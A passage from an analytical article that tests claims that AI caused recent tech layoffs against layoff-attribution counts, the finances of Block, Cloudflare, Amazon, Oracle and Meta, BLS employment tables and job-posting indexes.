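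Companies have an obvious motive for AI-washing, since blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting to weak sales or bad planning. Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at TradingPlatforms, argued that investors now see mass layoffs as a sign of discipline as long as the company presents them as a pivot to AI. Cisco's shares rose 17% in after-hours trading after its announcement, Monday.com's rose 2.3%, and ServiceNow's rose about 9% over the following week.

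These three share-price moves are weak evidence. ServiceNow announced its cuts alongside the news that its AI products had passed $1 billion in annual contract value, which investors would have liked in any case. The three companies were also picked because their shares rose, so they can't show what usually happens. A proper test would compare similar layoffs with and without an AI explanation, and would separate the effect of the layoffs from that of other company news that day. Executives may still act on what they believe investors want, even if they are wrong.

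Human Resources Director suggests that a company's AI plan resembles ordinary cost-cutting if it doesn't specify which tasks will change or what staff will learn. This seems a sensible test for doubtful cases, but it would be hard to apply to a list of layoffs where the only evidence is a sentence or two in a press release. The article also quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, who said the labor data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. The employers' statements could still be true, since even 112,713 cuts are few relative to the size of the US labor market.

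### Why they might understate it

Until recently, the worry was that employers were underreporting layoffs caused by AI. In July 2025, Challenger had found 75 cuts attributed to AI and about 20,000 attributed to technology more generally. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that month that companies were using the phrase "technological update" more than at any time in the past decade. He suspected that they were using it to hide some AI layoffs because they "don't want press on it".

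Besides bad press, an employer that names AI as the reason for job cuts may face obligations to a union. Montefiore's new contract would have required the hospital to meet with union leaders if it replaced workers with AI software. This gave the hospital a reason to avoid calling the software AI, and the union an equally good reason to call it that. Naming AI can also please investors while driving away remaining employees and potential hires, as Andy Challenger said in the July 2026 report.

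Layoff counts also normally leave out hiring freezes and contracts that aren't renewed, even when the employer cites AI. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, said in December 2023 that it would freeze hiring because tools like ChatGPT shortened certain tasks. The next month Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, chose not to renew about 10% of its contractors and said AI was part of the reason, according to Fortune (2024). Both cases are closer to displacement than Meta's cuts at Reality Labs, because the companies said they needed fewer people for the same work.

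These gaps could be large, but not every such decision lasts. CFO Dive reported that Klarna later slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that they had gone too far.

### New layoffs or new labels?

In about a year, employers went from hardly mentioning AI to citing it more than any other reason for job cuts. Andy Challenger described this as a swing from hedging to "aggressively citing it". If employers had changed only the reasons they gave, cuts attributed to AI would have risen and cuts attributed to other causes would have fallen, with little change in the total. The figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 roughly fit that pattern.

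Cuts linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, dominated early 2025, so the comparison has to leave them out. The 2025 figures are from CFO Dive, and the 2026 figures are from Challenger's reports.

| Reason given | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 75 | 101,743 |
| Technological update | about 20,000 | 1,353 |
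| No reason provided | 18,781 | 1,837 |
| Market and economic conditions | 154,126 | 82,115 |
| Restructuring | 64,487 | 54,661 |
| All reasons except DOGE | 445,878 | 442,778 |

Employers attributed over 100,000 more cuts to AI, while the total number of cuts stayed almost the same. "Technological update" nearly disappeared as a reason, which fits Andy Challenger's suspicion that some of those cuts had already involved AI. Far fewer employers left their cuts unexplained. The number blamed on market and economic conditions fell by 72,000, which could mean that business conditions had improved, or that companies that would once have blamed the economy were now blaming AI.

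However, relabeling can't be the whole explanation. Announced cuts at tech companies, which cite AI more than any other industry, rose from 76,214 to 139,156 between the same two periods, so more than the wording had changed. Relabeling also wouldn't show that the newer explanations are the false ones. The same shift would appear if a company hid AI's role in 2025 and admitted it in 2026, or if it truthfully blamed the economy in 2025 and falsely blamed AI in 2026.

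Rules requiring employers to report AI layoffs might not settle this. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements even more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. Whoever wrote the rules would also have to decide which of Lee's three kinds of AI layoff to ask about. A company like Meta could truthfully answer no if asked whether AI had taken over the work of the people it laid off, and yes if asked whether AI had anything to do with the decision.

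## Company records: job cuts while revenue grows

Chakrabarti also claims that the layoffs are happening while the industry's revenues grow. Readers can check this for companies listed on a stock exchange, which publish their revenue (what they take in from customers) every quarter. Amazon, Block, Oracle, Meta and Cloudflare all made large cuts between mid-2025 and mid-2026, about 64,000 jobs in total, and revenue was growing at each of them.

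So the claim is true of these five companies. Falling sales are the usual reason for job cuts, but a company with growing sales can have other reasons to cut staff, and these five gave several. Their growing sales alone therefore don't show that AI is behind the layoffs.

### What the companies cut, and why

Block made the boldest claim for AI. On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000 because new AI tools "can do more and do it better", according to *Block ditches 4,000 staff, because AI can do their jobs*. Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 rose only 3.6% from a year earlier, to about $6.25 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of what a company sells, rose 24%. Employees who worked on AI also lost their jobs, according to Fortune (2026).

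Block was already cutting staff before that announcement. Three weeks earlier, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that hundreds of employees had learned during performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. The company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). AI can't easily explain why Block was cutting staff at all, though it may be the reason the February cut was so much bigger than the earlier ones.

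Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, gave a similar explanation in May. It expected to cut about 1,100 people and to spend $140 million to $150 million doing so (Cloudflare, 2026). It had just over 5,000 employees, according to IT Reseller's *Cloudflare baut weltweit mehr als 1100 Stellen ab* (2026). In *Building for the future*, an email to staff, founders Prince and Zatlyn wrote that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months. Noqta reports that the cuts reached every team except salespeople with quotas, and that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now review all the code Cloudflare puts into service. Quarterly revenue rose 34% to $639.8 million, a company record.

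The 600% figure measures how much Cloudflare's staff used AI, not how much work AI finished. Usage can multiply quickly from a low base, and some of it may go on failed experiments. The code reviews are better evidence because engineers used to do that work, but they can't explain cuts in departments that write no code.

Amazon explained its two rounds of job cuts differently. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Together, the cuts came to about 10% of its corporate workforce, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs* (2026). Dabo (2026) lists cloud computing, retail, human resources and media among the units affected. In October, personnel chief Beth Galetti called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said the restructuring would free up money and talent for Amazon's biggest bets, according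 to The Signal's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs in latest restructuring push* (2026). In January, she wrote of "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026).

In the quarter before the first round of job cuts, Amazon reported revenue of $180.2 billion, 13% more than a year earlier, and a profit of $21.2 billion, so weak sales were not the reason for the cuts. ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026) described the company's performance as booming.

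Oracle's workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to 31 May 2026, and 92,000 of the remaining employees work outside the United States, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*. RTTNews reports that Oracle named AI as one reason for the cuts, along with changes in management, products and strategy, acquisitions, and poor performance. Those reasons could apply to almost any layoff, but Fortune (2026) gives a more specific explanation, which is that Oracle was moving from selling software licenses to renting out computing power and needed a different mix of staff. Oracle's revenue in the quarter to November 2025 was $16.1 billion, up 14%.

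In an April 2026 memo, Meta's personnel chief, Janelle Gale, wrote that the company was cutting about 8,000 people to run more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making" (OPB, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026). The memo did not mention automation. It was Meta's third round of cuts that year, after about 1,500 at Reality Labs in January and 700 across several units in March, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quartz (2026) lists recruiting, sales, global operations, Reality Labs and the Facebook division as targets of the May cuts, while IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* reported that engineering and product teams were affected most.

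Meta could afford to keep the people it laid off. In the quarter of the layoffs, its revenue was $60.8 billion, 28% more than a year earlier. Its profit fell 14% to $15.8 billion because costs grew 55% (Meta, 2026).

### Meta's change of plan

Two days before the May layoffs, Meta moved 7,000 employees into new groups working on AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). A layoff tracker records only the 8,000 people who lost their jobs, not those who were reassigned.

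Meta had planned more cuts for the second half of the year. In June, however, Mark Zuckerberg ruled out further layoffs in 2026 and admitted mistakes in the overhaul, as Gupta (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*. The reasons emerged in August, when *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) described internal documents showing that the plan failed after employees rebelled and the technology disappointed. Under a program called Project OT, Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60%. It canceled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than managers had expected, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*.

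וייזברג (2026), in *מטא בולמת גל פיטורים. הסיבה*, adds that Meta had planned the second wave of layoffs for November, and that its internal data showed more technical faults and longer repair times. AI may not have caused those faults, since a company that has just lost a tenth of its staff and moved thousands of others to new teams might have more breakdowns with any tools.

*Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that Meta spent a year telling managers to write code, but by September was asking some engineers in an important AI division whether they would like to manage teams again.

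This is some of the best evidence available on what executives were thinking, because it comes from internal documents rather than an announcement to investors. It counts against the idea that talk of AI replacing staff is only a cover story, since Meta's leaders evidently believed in the plan enough to prepare for it. It also suggests that AI was not ready to do the work of the people they had hoped to cut. That judgment applies to the agents Meta had in mid-2026 and to the layoffs it canceled. Better agents could revive the plan, and Meta did not announce that it would rehire the 8,000 people it cut in May.

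### What revenue per employee can show

If a company does the same business with fewer people, its revenue per employee rises. That makes it tempting to use the ratio as a measure of what AI has added:

revenue per employee = revenue ÷ number of employees

Block's revenue in 2025 was about $24.2 billion, and it ended the year with 10,205 employees, which is $2.37 million in revenue per employee. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $6.72 billion, an annual rate of $26.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). With about 6,000 employees, the size Dorsey had announced, that would be $4.48 million per employee, an increase of 89%.

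Block's revenue per employee rose 89%. Revenue grew by a factor of 26.9 ÷ 24.2 = 1.11 and the workforce shrank by a factor of 10,205 ÷ 6,000 = 1.70, which together give 1.11 × 1.70 = 1.89. If Block had kept all its staff and taken in the same revenue, the ratio would have risen by 11%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the layoff itself and is not a separate change.

The same effect appears at all five companies if revenue stays fixed and only the number of employees changes. The revenue figures below cover 2025 for Block, Amazon and Meta, and the year to May 2025 for Oracle. Cloudflare's figure is its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 multiplied by four.

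| Company | Revenue | Employees before and after | Revenue per employee before | After, with the same revenue | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | $24.2 billion | 10,205; about 6,000 | $2.37 million | $4.03 million | 70% |
| Amazon | $717 billion | 1.58 million; 1.55 million | $454,000 | $463,000 | 2% |
| Meta | $200 billion | 77,986; about 67,500 | $2.56 million | $2.96 million | 16% |
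| Oracle | $57.4 billion | 162,000; 141,000 | $354,000 | $407,000 | 15% |
| Cloudflare | $2.56 billion | about 5,000; about 3,900 | $512,000 | $656,000 | 28% |

Amazon's ratio barely changes because most of its employees work in warehouses and deliveries, which the corporate cuts did not affect. The table's headcount for Meta excludes about 8,000 people who had been told they were losing their jobs but were still included in the company's published figure for 30 June 2026. That figure was 75,472, down only 1% from a year earlier.

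The revenue part of the ratio doesn't measure AI's work either. Meta's advertising revenue grew 27% in the second quarter of 2026 because it showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each one (1.14 × 1.12 = 1.28). AI may have helped Meta choose better ads, which advertisers will pay more for. If so, AI improved a product, which would have raised revenue per employee even if Meta had laid nobody off.

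24/7 Wall St. credits the jump in Block's operating profit almost entirely to lending by Cash App, the company's payment app. New consumer loans grew 40%, to $19 billion. A lender can often lend more without hiring many more people. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, point to Cash App and steady consumer spending. 商傳媒 (2026), in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*, interprets the same results as a sign that AI and automation are making up for the layoffs.

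Two quarters after the cuts, Block's gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, so losing over 40% of its staff hadn't done it any obvious commercial harm. That fits Dorsey's account, but it fits equally well with Block having had thousands of employees it didn't need. Most of this quarter's revenue comes from products built in previous years, so any harm from having fewer people to build new ones may take a long time to appear.

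Block spent $636 million on product development in the third quarter, only 11% less than a year earlier, according to 商傳媒. If Block had cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff and hadn't replaced them with anything, spending should have fallen further. Block may have cut other departments more deeply, or it may have spent part of the savings on AI tools and higher pay, but the total alone doesn't show which.

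Revenue per employee also depends on which employees a company cuts. Meta's Reality Labs brought in $431 million in the second quarter, less than 1% of the company's revenue, and lost $4.6 billion. Cutting its staff raises Meta's revenue per employee almost automatically, because those employees brought in so little revenue. Moving work to contractors also raises the figure, because contractors don't count as employees.

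Revenue per employee also tends to rise at a growing software company even without generative AI, because once the company has built its software, serving another customer takes little extra work. Cloudflare's annual reports show revenue of $287 million and 1,270 employees in 2019, and $656 million and 2,440 employees in 2021. Its revenue per employee rose 19%, from $226,000 to $269,000, before ChatGPT existed.

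To show that AI had replaced people, a company would need to publish how much work it did, such as the number of support requests handled or features released, along with how many people did that work and what share AI did. None of the five companies backed its layoff announcement with such figures.

### How layoffs can pay for AI

Lee's AI page includes layoffs that pay for AI spending, whether or not AI does any of the laid-off workers' work. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on staff and wants to spend $1 billion on data centers without raising its total costs. It can lay off a tenth of its staff, then drop some of their work or leave it to the people who remain.

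Gale's memo justified the cuts at Meta that way, and Galetti's October memo gave a similar reason for those at Amazon. One way to check this reason is to compare the amounts involved. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and AI chips. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on it in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). It spent $72.2 billion in 2025, according to HRD's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce*.

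Meta didn't state the payroll savings in its announcements, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In the first half of 2025, before its spending on AI talent rose to its later level, stock awards to employees cost Meta $9 billion, or about $236,000 per employee per year, not counting salaries, bonuses and benefits. Assuming the 8,000 jobs cut in May cost an average of $500,000 a year each in total, the cuts save $4 billion a year.

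| Meta's cuts, at $500,000 a job | Saved per year | Share of $140 billion in capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 layoffs | $4 billion | 2.9% |
| 8,000 layoffs and 6,000 closed openings | $7 billion | 5.0% |

A different assumption about pay wouldn't change the conclusion. To cover $140 billion, each of the 8,000 people would have to cost Meta $17.5 million a year. Even if Meta had dismissed all of its roughly 79,000 employees, each would have had to cost almost $1.8 million a year. The first-year saving is also reduced by severance, for which Meta recorded $1.18 billion in the second quarter.

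Borrowing makes a far bigger difference to Meta's finances than the estimated savings do. Meta raised $24.9 billion by issuing debt in the second quarter of 2026, about six years' worth of those savings. It needed the cash because its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, had dropped from $8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $0.8 billion a year later. In the third quarter, free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion.

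The layoffs offset a good part of the spending's effect on yearly profit. A company spreads the cost of a data center over the years it expects to use the building and equipment, and subtracts a yearly charge, called depreciation, from its profit. Meta's depreciation and amortization (a similar charge for assets such as software) rose from $4.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the charge is about $8 billion a year higher. A payroll saving of $4 billion would cancel about half of the increase.

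The effect of job cuts on profit probably matters to executives whose shareholders watch it. Meta had told investors that its operating profit would be higher in 2026 than in 2025, and cutting staff is one of the faster ways to raise profit. The effect won't last, though. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, has warned of a "significant acceleration in infrastructure expense growth" (Quartz, 2026), and depreciation will keep rising as the new data centers open.

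Some of the money may have gone to other employees instead. The cost of Meta's stock awards rose from $4.8 billion to $7.7 billion between the same two quarters, while the number of employees hardly changed. That increase comes to $11 billion a year, nearly three times the estimated saving from the layoffs. The accounts don't show which jobs received it, but if much of it went to AI researchers, Meta was partly replacing many ordinary employees with fewer, very expensive ones.

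Oracle's savings from job cuts would also cover only a small part of its capital expenditure. That spending rose 162% in the year to May 2026, to $55.7 billion, and free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, according to Rallies' *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs*. If each job cut saved $150,000 a year, 21,000 fewer employees would save $3.2 billion, or 6% of the capital expenditure. That estimate is generous, because about two-thirds of Oracle's remaining staff work outside the United States, many of them presumably for lower pay. Severance and other exit costs came to $1.84 billion, as Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* describes the savings as cash redirected into data centers, which may be true of all of them. Oracle had $92.6 billion of debt at the end of its 2025 fiscal year, and it was borrowing more.

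The need for money is a believable reason for these cuts, particularly at Meta and Oracle, but it doesn't explain their size. A shortfall of tens of billions of dollars doesn't explain why a company would lay off 8,000 people rather than 4,000 or 16,000. Managers must also have thought they could do without those people, whether because of AI or because they had hired too many.

### Smaller teams or overstaffed companies?

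The executives argue that AI lets a small team do what used to take a large one. This is plausible for software, where much of the work is writing and checking code, and where people on large teams lose time keeping each other informed. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, made the same argument about Meta, telling investors that AI tools would automate tasks that had required large teams, SiliconANGLE reported. Li was less certain, saying that AI was changing too fast for Meta to forecast its ideal number of employees, according to Quartz.

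Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in technology companies, thinks there is a simpler explanation. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that nearly all large companies are overstaffed, many of them by 75%, and that "now they all have the silver bullet excuse: Ah, it's AI." The 75% is a guess, but his claim that companies use AI as a cover for correcting pandemic overhiring can be checked against the five companies' headcounts. The figures for 2019 and 2021 come from their annual reports.

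| Company | End of 2019 | End of 2021 | End of 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 3,835 | 8,521 | 10,205 | just under 6,000 (planned) |
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,608,000 | about 1.58 million | – |
| Meta | 44,942 | 71,970 | 78,865 | about 67,500 (June 2026) |
| Oracle | 135,000 (May 2020) | 143,000 (May 2022) | 162,000 (May 2025) | 141,000 (May 2026) |
| Cloudflare | 1,270 | 2,440 | just over 5,000 (early 2026) | about 3,900 after the cuts |

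Block fits the overhiring theory best. Its staff more than doubled in the first two years of the pandemic and kept growing afterward. But the February cut more than reversed that later growth, leaving Block with about 30% fewer people than at the end of 2021, even though its gross profit was running at almost three times its 2021 level. Some of the profit growth came with Afterpay, a lender that Block bought in January 2022. If overhiring is the whole explanation, Block must already have had far too many people in 2021.

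Amazon's workforce also doubled, but mostly because of warehouse hiring. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave two explanations for the company's job cuts: Amazon had said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers, and it had also been shrinking a workforce that swelled during the pandemic. *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) emphasized the second.

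The overhiring theory works less well for Meta, which had already corrected its pandemic hiring. It cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, according to Quartz, then grew back to almost 79,000 employees. Any excess in 2026 came largely from hiring after those cuts, when executives already knew the consequences of overhiring. The theory also works less well for Oracle, which hardly grew during the pandemic. Its headcount jumped after May 2022 largely because it bought Cerner, a medical-records company with about 28,000 employees, so any surplus staff would have come mostly from that acquisition.

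Cloudflare had 4,263 employees at the end of 2024 and had added more than 700 by early 2026. The May layoffs cut a few hundred more jobs than it had added. A critic could say that Cloudflare hired too fast and reversed course within 18 months. Prince could reply that AI tools improved greatly over the same period, so hiring that made sense in early 2025 no longer did a year later. Both explanations fit the rise and fall in headcount, so the figures can't show which is right.

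The other suspicion is that companies cut jobs to please investors. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading the day after it announced its cuts, Kurtenbach (2026) reported. Cloudflare's fell almost 19% after it announced cuts with much the same explanation, according to IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Era*. Both companies published quarterly results alongside their announcements, so investors were reacting to more than the layoffs. Still, Cloudflare's fall shows that an AI explanation doesn't guarantee a higher share price, and it should be considered alongside the three rises that Savisheva picked out. Executives may nevertheless have come to expect a rise after seeing Block's in February.

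More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company. It can have hired too many people, want money for data centers, and hope that AI will do the work of the people it lets go. Meta probably fits all three. Block is the strongest case for AI having replaced people, but the evidence is mostly Dorsey's word and the fact that business has held up since the cuts.

### Five companies and the rest of the industry

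The five companies account for about 64,000 job cuts, roughly 8% of the 828,622 in Chakrabarti's article. Reporters covered these layoffs heavily because the companies were large and doing well, so revenue growth is to be expected in this group. By contrast, Chegg cut staff because its revenue was falling, and many startups did so in 2022 because they were running out of money.

Total revenue for the companies in the tracker would be a better test, but no such total exists because many of them are private startups that don't publish accounts. Totals for the "tech sector" cover different companies, and a few giants dominate them. Revenue at Amazon and Meta together grew by about $100 billion in 2025, enough to outweigh falling sales at thousands of small firms. The sector total could therefore grow even if many of the layoffs happened at companies whose revenue was falling.

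## Official statistics and job postings: the net change in tech work

Government surveys count employees at private startups, which rarely publish accounts. Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th. Its industry totals rise when companies hire and fall when people leave, so they show the net change in jobs, which a layoff tracker can't. US tech has probably lost between 150,000 and 400,000 jobs on net since 2022, depending on which industries count as tech.

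### Which industries shrank

News reports often use the "information sector" as a stand-in for tech. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that this sector lost 342,000 jobs, or 11%, between its peak in November 2022 and April 2026, which implies a peak of about 3.11 million. The April total was the lowest since March 2021, according to Fortune (2026), so the sector had fewer jobs than at the start of 2022. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) gives 2.74 million for November 2026, about 375,000 jobs, or 12%, below the peak.

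But much of the information sector isn't tech. It includes film studios, broadcasters, phone companies and newspapers. According to CEPR (2026), an economic policy think tank, the film industry lost 127,300 jobs between November 2022 and April 2026, which is 37% of the sector's total loss. The sector also leaves out the largest tech industry, computer systems design, whose companies write custom software and run clients' computer systems.

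The October 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) has figures for each of these industries.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −25,600 (−1.1%) |
| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −23,500 (−2.6%) |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 480,700 | 454,800 | −25,900 (−5.4%) |
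| Web search and other information services | 183,700 | 184,300 | +600 (+0.3%) |
| Telecommunications | 594,100 | 559,100 | −35,000 (−5.9%) |
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | −19,600 (−5.6%) |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342,800 | 327,600 | −15,200 (−4.4%) |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 369,500 | 376,800 | +7,300 (+2.0%) |

The first four industries best match what most people mean by tech, although the second row includes newspaper and book publishers. Together they lost 74,400 jobs in a year, or 1.9%. Telecommunications, film and broadcasting lost almost as many, 69,800, from a workforce a third of the size. If AI coding tools were the main reason for the sector's decline, the heaviest losses should be in industries where programmers are concentrated, but computer systems design, which is one of them, had one of the smallest losses. The growth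 in semiconductors fits Chakrabarti's statement that chip engineering is an exception, although the count also includes factory workers.

Two annual BLS series go back further and also count the self-employed. Both are on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* covers computer systems design, and *Employment for Information* has an index for software publishers, which sell ready-made software.

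| Year | Jobs in computer systems design | Software publishers (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,477,400 | 146.6 |
| 2022 | 2,618,100 | 168.0 |
| 2023 | 2,622,900 | 171.8 |
| 2024 | 2,590,800 | 169.4 |
| 2025 | 2,579,200 | 171.7 |

Software publishers had about as many workers in 2025 as at their peak in 2023, and 17% more than in 2021. Computer systems design had 44,000 fewer jobs in 2025 than at its peak. Subtracting the 25,600 jobs it lost in the year to October 2026 from the 2025 figure leaves roughly 2.55 million. That is 2.6% below the peak and about midway between the 2021 and 2022 averages, or close to the level at the start of 2022.

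Tech employment in July 2026 was 4% below its 2022 peak, according to Daniel Zhao of Glassdoor, cited in the trade publication Channel Dive (2026). If Zhao's definition of tech resembles the first four rows of the October table, 4% is about 160,000 jobs. That is a much smaller contraction than "More Than 800,000 Tech Jobs Lost" suggests, even after allowing for the larger number being worldwide.

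All these figures may be revised. In December 2025, BLS's estimate of information employment for November was 2,915,000, according to FRED's *All Employees, Information*. Once a year BLS corrects its survey estimates against unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers, and by April 2026 FRED showed the November estimate as 2,848,000. The correction removed 67,000 jobs from the estimate, more than half the number the sector lost over the following year. People who argued in 2025 that tech employment was holding up were relying on numbers that were too high. The next correction is due in early 2027 and could raise or lower the estimates.

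Reclassification is another complication. BLS assigns each workplace to an industry by its main activity, and Wolf Street says many information workers have moved to similar work at workplaces in other categories. That is possible, since consulting firms added 45,700 jobs in the year to October and research laboratories added 18,200, but the totals don't show where the new employees came from.

### Software developers and computer programmers

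Industry figures mix programmers with accountants and salespeople. BLS divides people who write software into two main occupations. A software developer works out what a program should do, designs it, and writes the code or directs others who write it. A computer programmer mostly turns someone else's design into working code, then tests and repairs it.

The bureau publishes estimates for both in its Occupational Outlook Handbook, where it groups developers with software testers. The figures include the self-employed. They are only a rough guide to changes from year to year, because the surveys behind them aren't designed to measure them.

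| Year | Software developers and testers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.62 million | 174,000 |
| 2022 | 1.80 million | 147,000 |
| 2023 | 1.90 million | 139,000 |
| 2024 | 1.90 million | 121,000 |

Programming jobs fell by about 30% in three years. Over the same period, the number of developers and testers grew by more than 270,000, about five times the number of programming jobs lost. Some of the programmers may now be called developers, since employers have long been moving away from the title "programmer".

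Programmers' work is the closer match to what AI coding tools do, so displacement should show up there first. The losses in 2023 and 2024 are consistent with that. However, half of the decline had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Whatever caused the earlier losses may well have continued.

More recent evidence on developers points to slow growth rather than decline. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites a March 2026 paper by Leland Crane and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve. They found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but more slowly than before. The brief was co-written by Erika McEntarfer, who ran BLS until August 2025.

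Unemployment among computer workers is also lower than the headlines suggest. Channel Dive reported a rate of 3.1% for IT professionals in August 2026, against 4.1% for all workers. The IT rate was 3.9% in March, according to TechIntelPro's *Tech Employment Drops 15,000 Jobs in March 2026 as Postings Rise 9.7%* (2026). These two IT rates come from a household survey that reaches too few tech workers for a single month's figure to be reliable.

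The information sector's unemployment rate is much higher, at 6.4% in October, compared with 3.9% for the whole workforce on the same basis. This rate and the one for IT professionals cover different groups. Many of the sector's unemployed are presumably film crews, telephone technicians and journalists, and many IT professionals work outside the sector, at banks, hospitals and other employers. A low unemployment rate can also understate programmers' difficulties, because those who take worse jobs or give up looking no longer count as unemployed.

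### More layoffs or fewer hires?

An industry can shrink because it lays off more people or because it hires fewer. BLS measures both in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Across the whole economy, employers hired 5.1 million people in July 2026 and 3.1 million workers quit, according to a summary by the staffing firm Kelly Services, which called the market "low fire, low hire". There were 1.67 million layoffs that month, or about one for every three hires.

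A small drop in hiring can shrink an industry without any extra layoffs, because hiring is much larger than the net change in jobs. The information sector lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November 2026, or about 9,000 a month. Nationally, hiring in July equaled 3.2% of all jobs. At that rate the information sector would hire about 88,000 people a month, and a drop of a tenth would account for the entire loss. Information companies probably hire less often than employers such as restaurants. If they hire at half the national rate, hiring would have to fall by a fifth.

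Judging by the layoff counts, reduced hiring seems to have been a larger problem than layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Lee's tracker recorded less than half as many tech layoffs in 2025 as in 2023. If layoffs had been the main cause of the weak job market, it should have improved a great deal. But Zhao said in 2026 that job opportunities in tech were probably worse than during the 2008 financial crisis.

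Layoffs matter more again in 2026. Challenger's count of tech cuts through November was 16% higher than a year earlier. By August, tech companies had announced more than 155,000 cuts and just over 19,000 hires, according to Channel Dive. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance because companies announce large layoffs but rarely announce that they are filling ordinary vacancies. If the two numbers were a complete record, tech would have lost about 136,000 jobs in eight months, nearly twice what the four closest industries in the BLS data lost in a year.

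Layoff trackers miss the jobs that companies leave empty, which matters for judging AI's part in the losses. Human-resources executives say they see AI's effects more in merged roles and reduced hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR.

### Software job postings since 2020

Job postings show demand for workers before employers hire them. The large job site Indeed publishes an index that compares postings with their level in early 2020, just before the pandemic. Software postings dipped in spring 2020, then rose to more than double that level by early 2022. They were already falling steeply when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

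O'Brien (2025) reported in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse* that by July 2025, tech postings were 36% below their early-2020 level. Software postings had once been at more than twice their early-2020 level, so they had lost over two-thirds of their peak. Brendon Bernard, an economist at Indeed, told O'Brien that the plunge in tech hiring "started before the new AI age" and that tech postings had moved much like those in the rest of the economy, including postings for jobs with little exposure to AI.

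Developer postings have recovered a little since then. Careeronaut (2026), a careers site, put Indeed's index for software developers at 33% below its February 2020 level in May 2026. If that is comparable with the July 2025 figure, the index rose from 64 to 67, or about 5%, in ten months. It would have to rise by almost 50% more to return to its February 2020 level of 100. According to SIEPR, Guillermo Gallacher of Indeed found that developer postings had grown faster than those for other occupations over the year to July 2026.

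CompTIA, a company that sells IT training and certificates, also reported a rise in postings. Its *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) counted 57,386 for software developers in a month in mid-2026, up 2,052 from the month before. It also counted 13,855 for cybersecurity engineers and analysts and 17,267 for AI engineers, the latter down 286. Chakrabarti was right that these specialties are in demand, but the downturn has affected them too. In July 2025, postings for machine-learning engineers were well above their pre-pandemic level but below their 2022 peak, according to Bernard.

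More postings don't guarantee more jobs. In March 2026, tech postings rose 9.7%, the third monthly increase in a row, while tech companies' employment fell by 15,000. A company may advertise for AI engineers while it lays off recruiters, or leave a posting up for a job it isn't in a hurry to fill. Even so, a recovery in developer postings is hard to explain if companies have concluded that AI can do most of a developer's work.

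### Three stages of the decline

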